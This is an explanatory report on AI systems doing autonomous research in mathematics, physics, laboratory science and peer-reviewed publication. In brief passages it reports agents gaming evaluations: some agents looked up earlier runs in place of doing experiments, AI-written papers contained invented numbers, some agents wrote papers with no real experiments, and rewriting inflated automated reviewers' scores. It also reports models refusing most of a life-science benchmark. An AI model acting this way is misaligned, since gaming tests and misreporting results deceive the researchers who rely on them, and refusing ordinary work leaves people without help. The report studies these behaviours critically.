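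Their own best autonomous result, a paper that calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, was A2. Their solutions to Erdős problems were A0 or A1, although some of the problems had been open for decades. They concluded that many Erdős problems stay open because they are obscure rather than difficult.

Level 2 deliberately covers nearly everything professional mathematicians publish, so an A2 result does not show that AI has matched them. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to Level 3.

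They also propose supporting each rating with a human-AI interaction card, which lists who asked what and what the AI replied, with links to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the A2 paper shows a person asking for the constants in three cases, one after another, and Aletheia solving each. Evidence of this kind would have settled the argument over M23.

### Four results from autumn 2026

Nobody has officially rated the famous results of this autumn, but there is enough information to give them provisional places.

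| Result | Autonomy | Significance | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | C | 4 | The exchanges between Alpöge and Claude |
| Unique Games Conjecture | A | 3 or 4 | The prompt and the record of the run for this proof |
| Invariant subspace problem | A | 3 | Any hints that people gave, and specialists' view of the result |
| Minimum spanning trees | A, close to C | 3 | The exchanges with the model, and independent readers |

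The Riemann hypothesis has the clearest claim to Level 4, since many theorems in number theory assume it. Its autonomy is harder to rate. Alpöge described himself as discovering the proof while "working with Claude". He guided the approach at first, but in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Claude had already made a major improvement on decades-old work on the problem by early September. The autonomy rating is C if Alpöge's guidance was essential and A if Claude would have found the proof without it. Anthropic could investigate this by giving the same model only the statement of the hypothesis several times.

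The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which in practice means infeasible. OpenAI proved it on 6 October and supplied a Lean version of the proof. The argument for a rating of 4 is that computer scientists had built a large body of work on the assumption that the conjecture was true. The A rating depends on OpenAI's statement, reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), that most of its October results came from one prompt to one agent. That statement may not cover this proof, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

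A matrix of complex numbers always has at least one direction that it stretches or shrinks without turning. The invariant subspace problem is whether a similar fact holds for every bounded operator on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, namely that the operator maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and that proof checkers accepted a formal version.

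Claude is the paper's named author, but this is weak evidence for an A because companies and universities follow different customs about authorship. Google DeepMind's A2 paper has human authors, although AI produced all its mathematics, because Feng and colleagues think only a person can be accountable for a paper. A record of the prompts would be much more useful than the byline.

The fourth result is an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the least total weight. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted it on 23 November. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. On his blog, Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal human intervention. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the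 work. Level A allows this human work, unless the simplification contributed an essential idea.

Its significance is harder to judge. The problem had been open for decades, but an algorithm that uses random choices had already reached the same speed in the 1990s. The scale's test for Level 3 also suits this field poorly, because theoretical computer scientists usually announce their best work at conferences rather than in the five mathematics journals.

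All the ratings at Level 3 are predictions, since those journals often take more than a year to review a paper. A Lean proof can't speed up this part of the judgement, because it shows that a result is correct but not whether it is important.

### Well-defined calculations in physics

Theoretical physics has no equivalent of Lean in general use, but many of its calculations end in a number that someone can check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists. In one, the agent has to redo a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions. It has to find the paper, adapt the equations, handle points where they break down and solve them numerically. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

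GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of about $2.30. The problem it missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right. Without internet access both scored 46, so they seem to have memorised much of the literature the problems depend on.

Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first but proved right when the specialists checked and found mistakes in their own solutions. This is impressive evidence of accuracy, although an error shared by Astra and a specialist would probably have gone unnoticed. No group of physicists took the same test, so the comparison with human experts relies on the contributors' estimates of how long the problems would take.

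Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher extends an existing result with known techniques. They deliberately left out important open questions and advised contributors to publish those instead. Most of the creative work comes before a physicist has a problem like these, when someone proposes a theory, thinks of an interesting question about it and finds a calculation that would answer the question. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is still worth doing. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are not good at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems they focus on details that people may find dull.

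A correct number is also weak evidence that the argument behind it is sound, because two mistakes can cancel out. *PHYRD* (2026) aims to test more of the reasoning, with 63 problems in which the AI derives published results and 43 in which it works out what follows when a condition of the theory changes. The failures include missing arguments and misunderstandings of a theory's structure as well as algebra mistakes. People still choose which condition to change, so even this benchmark doesn't test whether the AI can decide what is worth asking.

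Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent in theoretical physics, although agents can do the field's calculations about as well as its specialists. In mathematics, by contrast, solving a problem posed long ago can itself be a breakthrough.

### Famous problems and everyday research

Famous problems are unlike most mathematical research. They have exact statements, large literatures and an importance that everyone accepts, and an AI company may spend heavily to solve one. Mathematicians spend most days on vague questions, lemmas that may be false and definitions that don't quite work. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show how far AI can get on a famous problem, but not how often it succeeds at this everyday work.

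The First Proof project comes closer to everyday work. Mathematicians contributed lemmas they had proved in their own research but not published. In February, Aletheia solved six of the first ten when experts counted the better of its two runs, and returned nothing for the other four. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, expert referees passed at least one of four AI systems on seven of ten problems. These are high rates for research lemmas, but the contributors had already found the right lemma to prove and knew that a short proof existed, which saves a great deal of time.

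The spanning tree algorithm may be a better guide to ordinary research than the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The October release and the invariant subspace paper came from models that only their developers could run, but the spanning tree work used GPT-6.2 Astra, which is publicly available. Aaronson says this way of working has become standard in theoretical computer science. If so, many results that now appear under human names at levels H and C would not exist without AI.

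### Adequacy, parity or neither

Mathematics is easier to place on Cotra's stages than most fields because it needs no technicians or reagents, and a proof checker could still reject false theorems without any mathematicians. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 problems with no human guidance, so AI alone would make enough progress for adequacy until the existing open problems ran out.

The harder case comes when AIs have used up the problems that people left and must find new ones. People chose all four of the famous problems above, as well as OpenAI's 4,000 and every question in FrontierMath. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, doubted that AI was much good at finding suitable open problems, though he had the unusual requirement that each solution be both interesting and checkable by a program. In a small example to the contrary, a person asked Google DeepMind's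 Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" of an Erdős problem. It proposed one, which the human authors extended further and proved.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers whether AI left to itself would develop a separate "AI mathematics" that people already know or find uninteresting. Its proofs would pass Lean's checks, but mathematicians might not consider them progress. However, one worthwhile theorem a year among thousands of dull ones would be enough for adequacy. AI that can solve problems of this difficulty could almost certainly manage that, so mathematics has very probably reached adequacy.

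Parity is less clear, because it requires AIs alone to achieve more than mathematicians alone. AIs may already be ahead on the narrow measure of settling exactly stated problems. At least a quarter of Bloom's 68 problems were settled within two months, after people had failed to solve them for years. But this comparison is unfair to people, because Bloom could choose only from problems that were still open, which excluded every Erdős problem that mathematicians had already solved. The Riemann hypothesis can't establish parity either, because it shows what a mathematician and an AI can do together.

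Mathematicians also invent definitions, build theories and explain results to each other, and 25 Fields medallists argued in September that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) observed in July that even the most impressive AI contributions had applied known techniques. That may no longer be true, because Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the October proof introduces a completely new construction. A new construction in one proof still falls short of a new theory that other people want to use, so AI systems have not been shown to match human mathematicians across the whole field.

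Without the mathematicians, the field would also still depend on a great deal of human work. Engineers at a few companies built the models, and volunteers wrote much of Mathlib, including the statement that Alpöge's proof had to match. Under Cotra's stages, the field can keep such tools but not people like Alpöge, who was doing mathematics despite working for an AI company.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* suggests an experiment that would not require human researchers to stop working. A company could train a model only on mathematics from before a certain year, let it choose its own questions, and compare its discoveries with what people later found. If the model reached the same important theories, or others that mathematicians wanted to study, that would be much better evidence of parity than solving another problem.

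## Laboratory sciences, where answers need experiments

In biology, chemistry and materials science, the verifier is usually an experiment, which lacks most of a proof checker's advantages for an AI. Yeast takes days to grow, reagents cost money, two identical dishes can give different readings, and a person or robot has to move the liquids. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that a single biomedical test settles only part of the question.

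Noise in a test can make most of a laboratory's apparent discoveries wrong. Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 compounds, 100 of which work against a parasite. Its test detects 90% of the good compounds and wrongly passes 2% of the others. The laboratory gets 90 true hits and 198 false ones, so more than two-thirds of its hits are wrong. If the errors are random, repeating the test on all the hits leaves about 81 true ones and 4 false ones. But some compounds give a false reading for a chemical reason, such as glowing at the wavelength the instrument measures. These will pass every time the test is repeated, so someone has to think of a different test.

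### Adam and the missing yeast genes

Adam, the first of King's robot scientists, began work at the end of 2005. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) but did not know which genes carried the instructions for them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how Adam looked for these genes:

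1. **Finding a gap.** Adam searched a logical model of yeast's chemistry for enzymes with no known gene.
2. **Forming a hypothesis.** It looked up the genes for the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched yeast's own genes for similar sequences. Each good match became a hypothesis that this gene makes that enzyme.
3. **Making a prediction.** From the model, it worked out which nutrients should change the growth of a yeast strain that lacked the gene.
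4. **Running the experiment.** Robots grew that strain and normal yeast, each with and without the nutrient, and measured how cloudy the liquid became as the cells multiplied.
5. **Interpreting the result.** Software worked out growth rates from the measurements, tested whether the prediction held, and used the answer to update the model.

Adam could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days. It formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses with high confidence. Human biologists then verified three conclusions by hand, and a closer search of the literature found evidence for six more. That evidence makes the six more likely to be right but less surprising.

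Adam also drew one wrong conclusion, which shows a weakness of experiments as verifiers. It predicted that a gene called YIL033C makes the enzyme glutaminase, and experiments with 11 nutrients agreed. The gene turned out to make part of a different protein, which helps to regulate yeast's metabolism and could explain the same growth patterns. Adam's model had no way to represent that kind of regulation, so Adam could not consider the rival explanation. More repetitions would only have made it more confident. (The gene may do both jobs, in which case Adam was right after all.)

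While Adam ran, people only supplied yeast strains and consumables, removed waste and maintained the equipment. They had already chosen to study yeast, built the model of its chemistry, decided that every hypothesis would link one gene to one enzyme, and designed a type of experiment that could test such a link.

### Eve and the search for drugs

Eve, Adam's successor, looks for compounds that might become drugs. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) used it mainly against parasites that cause tropical diseases. Its tests rely on genetically altered yeast. In one malaria test, Eve grows three strains together and adds a compound. The first strain depends on an enzyme from the parasite, the second on a drug-resistant version of that enzyme, and the third on the human version. A promising compound slows the growth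 of the first two strains but not the third, which suggests that it would harm the parasite without poisoning the patient.

Eve can work in three modes. It first screens a random part of its compound library, at a rate of more than 10,000 compounds a day. It then retests the hits at several doses to rule out false positives. In the third mode, it fits an equation that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, and uses this to choose the next 64 compounds to test. It favours compounds with high predicted activity, but also those whose activity is uncertain, because testing them improves the equation. Eve could not make new compounds, so it chose from the untested ones in its library.

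The best-known results owe less to AI than this description suggests. Eve found that TNP-470, a compound previously investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme in *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the malaria parasites. In a separate test on the enzymes, the parasite's version was 1,000 times as sensitive to the compound as the human one. But Williams and colleagues found TNP-470 with the first two modes, which test every compound in the library and retest the hits, and didn't need the mode that learns from its results. Earlier studies had also shown that TNP-470 acts against a related malaria parasite, so the new finding was that it had an additional target. *Genesis* (2024) instead names triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, as Eve's most significant discovery, and reports that it blocks the same enzyme in two malaria parasites, including drug-resistant forms.

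People chose the diseases and target enzymes, and engineered the yeast, which took about one person-month and $15,000 for each test. The economic case for the learning mode comes from a cost model, in which choosing compounds with AI was more economical than testing the whole library.

### Self-driving laboratories since Eve

Eve's cycle of choosing, testing and choosing again became the pattern for self-driving laboratories. King lists several. A-Lab makes inorganic materials, using predictions and recipes from the literature. SAMPLE designs, builds and tests proteins. Fast-Cat maps the trade-offs between goals for a catalyst, such as a faster reaction and less waste. All of them search a space that people defined in advance, using instruments that people chose, so they reach closed-loop autonomy at best on King's scale.

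The machines also need maintenance. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on laboratories that run around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. An AI agent might soon handle remote repairs, which require a diagnosis and a network connection, but a person still has to replace a cracked vial or free a jammed gripper by hand. Mistakes also do more damage than they do in software, because a wrong command can wreck an instrument or use up a scarce material.

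Eve now has language models and automated reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave Eve data on yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. The system identified questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and refined its ideas. For now, its developers expect such systems to assist scientists, with people setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results. Adam also studied yeast, some twenty years ago. Yeast suits this work because it is small, grows quickly and has been modelled in unusual detail.

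### Co-Scientist and Robin

Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, can propose hypotheses on far more subjects than Adam could. But neither has its own robots, so people carried out the physical experiments. *Nature* published papers on both systems in 2026.

Co-Scientist runs several agents that generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. Its developers tried it on three problems, each set by people. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it proposed existing drugs, some of which inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. For liver fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up, it proposed new targets among the proteins that control gene activity. Drugs aimed at them reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. For the third problem, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, it proposed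 a mechanism that microbiologists had already found by experiment but had not yet published.

Robin covers more of the cycle because it also analyses the results. Its developers had it work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. Researchers tested the drugs on cells, and Robin used the data to refine its suggestions. It picked out ripasudil, an existing eye drug, which helped the cells clear more debris. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the drug switched on, and its analysis pointed to ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

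The bacterial result is the best evidence that these systems can reason to a correct explanation, since the answer was unpublished. It resembles a successful shadow evaluation, though the microbiologists had already picked out a puzzle that had an interesting answer. The drug results are weaker evidence of a useful discovery, because many compounds that work on cells in a dish fail in patients. Neither set of experiments tested whether the drugs improved patients' sight or leukaemia.

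A few successes also don't establish a success rate. If a system proposes 30 drugs and three work, the value of its advice depends on how many would have worked if a specialist had chosen the 30, or if they had been picked at random from drugs of the same type. Zitnik similarly complains that the field's loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

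When an AI proposes a correct hypothesis about a real disease, it is hard to know how much the AI worked out and how much it had read. Rowstron and Chadha, researchers at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, tried to remove this doubt in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). They built five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, and gave each about five hidden rules that differ from the laws on Earth.

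The agent, Albert, gets three to six simulated instruments. After initial measurements, one part of Albert proposes competing hypotheses and experiments. A second part picks the most useful experiment, and a third carries it out. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Every AI model runs inside this same structure, so differences in scores should come mostly from the models.

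A model can do well on an ordinary science test by remembering the answer, but here its memory is misleading. Suppose, to invent an example, that plants in the ecology world grew faster in the dark. A model that relied on its training would give the plants plenty of light in every experiment and might never find the rule. Rowstron and Chadha keep the real rules secret so that future models can't train on them. They also had to isolate the runs from each other because some agents searched for records of earlier attempts instead of doing their own experiments.

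In the June results, the best two models had very different strengths:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

Each world had about five rules, and GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 rules. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months, but some rules in the last three worlds were not found by any model. The results are enough to reject the strong claim that language models can only repeat or slightly rearrange laws they have already seen. The models can still draw on general patterns from their training, such as thresholds and feedback, as human scientists can.

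The scoring is generous because it counts the best of three runs and doesn't penalize false rules. A theory with three true rules and two false ones scores the same as a theory with only the three true ones, though in a real laboratory the false ones could waste months. But the scoring is harsh on rules that are nearly right, which get no credit. The larger problem is that no human scientists tried the same worlds, so nobody knows whether 18 of 25 is a good score.

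In a companion test, the agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best possible material. This test adds slight errors to the readings of properties such as hardness, and it also lowers the score for each experiment after the first 15. When the agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, while GPT-5.4 used 35. The difference hardly matters in a simulation, but if each experiment took a day and they ran one after another, Gemini 3.1 would need about five months and GPT-5.4 would need five weeks.

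Being able to write code helped surprisingly little overall. Some agents used code for small, useful calculations, while others wrote elaborate search programs that ran out of time or memory.

### Written tests of laboratory judgement

Most tests in these sciences involve no experiments, not even simulated ones. OpenAI's LifeSciBench has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with industry experience. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) sorts the tasks into seven kinds of work: handling evidence, analysis, design, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation (connecting laboratory findings to patients) and communication. Specialists wrote a marking scheme, or rubric, for each task, with 25 criteria on average. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

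In one task, the model receives measurements of gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour. It has to group the measured spots by cell type and recommend one or two treatments. It earns 10 points for noticing that no group consists of immune cells, and 3 more for adding that certain immune treatments may therefore work less well.

The best model in June was GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, which earned an average of 57.6% of the points and passed 36.1% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives its pass rates for some of the categories:

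| Type of task | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Communication (only nine tasks) | 71.1% |
| Translation | 57.7% |
| Design and optimisation | 30.7% |
| Analysis | 30.3% |
| Tasks with text alone | 45.1% |
| Tasks with files or web links | 28.1% |
| Answers that are DNA sequences or chemical structures | 24.0% |

GPT-Rosalind was therefore much better at explaining evidence than at producing something a technician could use. A rubric may even overstate its ability to do the latter. For example, a plan for joining pieces of DNA that gets one end wrong may earn 80% of the points and pass, even though the pieces won't join. No human experts took the test, so the pass rates can't be compared with human performance. The 453 outside reviewers rated how realistic the tasks were, and over 96% approved.

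By September, OpenAI was reporting 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without stating whether these were point scores or pass rates. The best result rose over the summer by less than three percentage points if they are point scores, or by 24 if they are pass rates. The September table also refers to a version of the test called Gold v1, whose tasks may differ from June's. Anthropic's Fable models are missing because they refuse most of the questions, so the test can't show which company has the best model.

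*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), a set of 1,125 shorter questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The questions come from research projects that specialists cared about, such as finding new ways to make the malaria drug artemisinin. The best models of 2025 scored between 0.60 and 0.75 on SDE, depending on the field. By comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.86 on a widely used quiz of advanced science questions.

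The spread of scores matters more than the averages. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning syntheses, or working backwards from a molecule to ingredients that a chemist can buy. It scored only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance) spectrum. NMR measures how atoms in a strong magnet respond to radio waves, and the pattern of peaks shows which atoms are near each other. Chemists constantly use NMR to check what they have made, so an AI with these scores could plan a reaction and then fail to recognise the product.

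The 0.23 depends heavily on the type of problem. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from spring 2025 on simpler spectra, giving them each molecule's formula, and the models that reason before answering solved 73 to 94%. On more complex spectra of other molecules, it reports 10 correct structures out of 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models are several generations old, so neither 0.85 nor 0.23 is a guide to what AI can do in December 2026.

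Song and colleagues also had the models work through eight whole projects, proposing ideas, receiving feedback and trying again. The models' question scores predicted their project results poorly. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reports that models with good scores on synthesis questions proposed routes that did not work. This can happen because errors add up over a route. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time, it gets a whole six-step route right only 38% of the time.

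Models that knew little about transition metal complexes (molecules built around a metal atom) still found the best ones among millions of possibilities, because they used each round of feedback to correct their guesses. Judged by a written test, they would have seemed poor at this task. LifeSciBench leaves out this feedback, since a model answers only once and gets no results to learn from.

Song and colleagues also found that the leading models tended to make the same mistakes. On 22 questions about making porous materials called metal-organic frameworks, four models from different companies all failed the same four questions. Having a second company's AI check the first is therefore a much weaker test than repeating the experiment.

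### Stages in biology, chemistry and materials science

None of the three fields has reached adequacy as a whole, because most laboratories still can't run without technicians. A few automated ones could run for a while, but they would need restocking. If reagent deliveries count as part of the supply chain, like electricity, then Adam was very nearly adequate for its one question by 2009, though it would have run out of work once it had dealt with the enzymes in its model. Materials science is probably closest to improving on Adam, because robots can make and measure many materials without help, and a search for a stronger or more efficient material can go on for years. That supports a claim of adequacy in some narrow areas of materials science, but not in the field as a whole.

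If technicians stayed and followed the AI's instructions, AI systems would very probably pass in all three fields. Co-Scientist and Robin already worked much like this with considerably weaker models than today's, although people chose the problems.

AI systems cannot reach parity without the technicians, because human scientists made steady progress for centuries without AI. Whether they can reach it with the technicians is unknown, because no trial has compared AI-led laboratories with scientists working without AI. Such a trial would need only two groups of laboratories with the same technicians, budget and broad goal, and each group could keep its own list of questions.

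Equipment limits adequacy in the strict sense. The AI needs robots that can handle many kinds of sample, restock themselves and recover when something breaks, and a better language model would not directly provide any of these. The evidence suggests that intelligence also limited parity with technicians, at least until this summer. In Rowstron and Chadha's worlds the instruments never broke and results came back at once, yet the best models still missed at least two of the five rules in three of the worlds. Running GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in the same worlds would show how much of that limit remains.

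Intelligence and equipment can also substitute for each other. Suppose that one of 1,000 genes controls a trait, and each experiment takes four days. A laboratory that tests one gene at a time will need about 2,000 days on average. A cleverer scientist might design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining genes and finish in ten experiments, or 40 days. A robot that can run 1,000 experiments at once could test every gene in four days without any clever design.

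Neither helps much when the process under study is itself slow. Better choices can reduce the number of failed drugs that reach patients, and robots can prepare the doses, but a trial that tests whether a drug still protects someone's sight after two years has to run for two years.

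## Peer review as a test of whole papers

Every science already has a way to judge a whole piece of research. In *peer review*, other researchers in the field read a paper and recommend whether a journal or conference should accept it. This needs no scoring program or proof checker, so it looks like a natural test for an AI that writes papers. In 2025 a paper by The AI Scientist got through it, which suggests a simple argument:

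1. Scientists judge each other's work by peer review.
2. An AI wrote a paper that passed peer review.
3. Therefore, AI can do research at the level of a human scientist.

The first two statements are broadly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Peer review must also be hard to pass, the paper must be typical of the AI's work, and reviewers must be able to tell sound research from unsound research that is written up convincingly.

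### How The AI Scientist wrote its paper

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. They chose the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. A workshop is a small specialist meeting attached to a conference, and this one collected cases where promising ideas had failed. The version of The AI Scientist in the trial needed only the workshop's theme, not a template of working code.

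The system searches a database of papers and drops any idea too close to existing work. It then writes and runs several versions of an experiment, tries to repair those that crash, and builds on those that work. It starts by getting a basic version running, then tunes it, runs the main experiments, and finally removes or changes parts of the method to see which matter. To write the paper, it fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots, and looks up papers to cite.

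The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15. People then chose what to submit. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the same article, reports that the successful paper came from a pool of 25 ideas, 8 attempts at the experiment and 24 drafts. The team checked that the idea suited the workshop, the code ran and did what the idea required, and the formatting was right, but nobody edited the text.

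The team submitted three of the 43 papers the workshop reviewed. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw all three, so the workshop never formally accepted the highest-scoring paper, though the organisers said they very probably would have.

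### One success in three

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. If three papers each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Even at the main conference's rate, at least one of three ordinary submissions would be accepted 69% of the time.

The result is also compatible with a system whose papers are much worse than ordinary ones. If each paper had only a 20% chance of passing, at least one of three would still pass 49% of the time. The actual result, exactly one pass, is about twice as likely at 20% as at 70% (38% against 19%). The paper that passed ranked in the top 45% of submissions, somewhat above the threshold for passing, but at least one of three typical submissions would rank that high 83% of the time.

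Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without any human selection, along with many others. They are right, so an AI could write an acceptable workshop paper by itself in 2025, but this doesn't show that the paper was typical of the system's output. People chose the three submissions from 37 drafts, and a laboratory that received all 37 would still have to find the good one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an independent test of The AI Scientist by Beel and colleagues. Coding errors ruined 5 of 12 experiments, and 4 of the 7 resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

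The AI Scientist's developers also judged that one of their three papers met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's. A system built on today's models might do far better. To find out, someone could submit 100 of its papers, chosen at random, which would measure an acceptance rate of around 70% to within about 9 percentage points. That would ask a lot of volunteer reviewers, who would have to write about 390 reviews at the ratio of reviews to submissions that Liu and colleagues give for ICLR 2026.

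### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper was about helping a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as unseen arithmetic expressions. The AI Scientist penalised the network for large jumps between its representations of successive symbols. The penalty did not improve the network's performance, but the negative result suited the workshop's theme.

When the team examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples were also in the training data. The network had therefore already seen most of the expressions that were supposed to be unfamiliar, which made the experiment a poor test of the idea. Someone who read only the paper could hardly have noticed the overlap.

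The paper was also unclear about where the penalty applied. In the code, it acted on the network's inputs, but the reviewer who gave the 7 described it as acting on the hidden state, the network's internal memory. A reviewer who gave a 6 chose a confidence level indicating that they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

Reviewers have similar trouble with human papers. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Yamada and colleagues, one committee accepted 206 of these papers, and the other accepted only 99 of those 206. Partly because of this inconsistency, Kirgis and colleagues had a hidden paper's authors grade the agents instead. Averaging over many submissions would cancel out random disagreement, but it would not correct for a fault that no reviewer can see.

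### Automated reviewers

An *automated reviewer* is a language model that reads a paper and returns scores, criticisms and a verdict. Developers use one to get quick feedback when a system writes hundreds of papers. The AI Scientist's reviewer writes five reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, then combines them into a decision, as a senior member of a conference committee would.

To calibrate the automated reviewer, the team ran it on ICLR papers and compared its verdicts with the conference's decisions. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about 65% of the time on the papers from 2017 to 2024. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, the automated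 reviewer's balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as that of one NeurIPS committee in predicting the other's decisions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, checked another automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, on 200 papers from ICLR 2025. Its reviews include no verdict, so the researchers read each one and decided whether it amounted to an acceptance.

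| Reviewer | Accepts papers that the conference accepted | Accepts papers that the conference rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 76% | 52% | 62% |

The human committee and the automated reviewer have equal scores in the first two rows, but they tend to make opposite errors. The human committee rejects many papers that the other committee liked, while the automated reviewer accepts half of the papers that the conference turned down. Leniency is a serious fault when most papers are weak. If 5 papers in 100 deserve acceptance, the automated reviewer would, at these rates, accept about 4 of them and 49 of the other 95.

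The wording of the instructions can greatly change how strict the reviewer is. When the team told a version of their reviewer to reject papers if uncertain, the share of rejected papers it accepted fell from 45% to 18%, with almost no change in balanced accuracy. Under its usual instructions, the reviewer rejected all three workshop submissions. After the team adjusted the instructions to a workshop's standard, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. That is encouraging, but picking one of the three papers at random would match the human reviewers' preference a third of the time.

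Developers also use such scores as evidence of progress. Lu and colleagues report that The AI Scientist's papers score higher when it runs on newer models. The trend is clear, but the reviewer reads only the paper, so its scores can't distinguish better research from better writing. Tang, Xia and colleagues also rely on language-model judges in *AI-Researcher* to conclude that their system's papers approach human quality.

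### Writing to please the reviewer

Suppose a system writes 20 drafts, keeps the one with the highest score and starts the next round from it. If the reviewer rewards confident introductions and can't check whether an experiment ran, confident introductions will carry over from round to round and nothing will filter out invented results, even if the system has no intent to deceive.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes BadScientist, an extreme test in which agents wrote papers without doing real experiments. Automated reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that even a single AI rewrite of each paper raised AI reviewers' scores for 60 human papers from ICLR 2026, whichever models did the rewriting and reviewing.

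Changes in style have a limited effect on AI reviewers' scores, however, and invented evidence is probably a greater danger. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rewriting papers without changing their scientific content tended to raise low scores but lower high ones, and repeated rewriting produced smaller and smaller gains. Some of the rise in low scores may be due to chance, because a paper with an unusually low first score tends to score higher on any second review. Asking for a stricter review lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to style.

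Liu and colleagues model how the habits of authors and reviewers could affect each other across a field. Let *x* be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and *y* the share of reviews that rely on quick signals of quality. Writing for acceptance benefits an author by α + β*y* more than riskier, exploratory research does, and quick reviewing benefits a reviewer by γ + κ*x* more than careful reading does. If α and γ are negative but α + β and γ + κ are positive, writing for acceptance is the better choice only when enough reviews are quick, and quick reviewing is the better choice only when enough authors write for acceptance. The field can then settle into either careful or superficial work, depending on where it starts.

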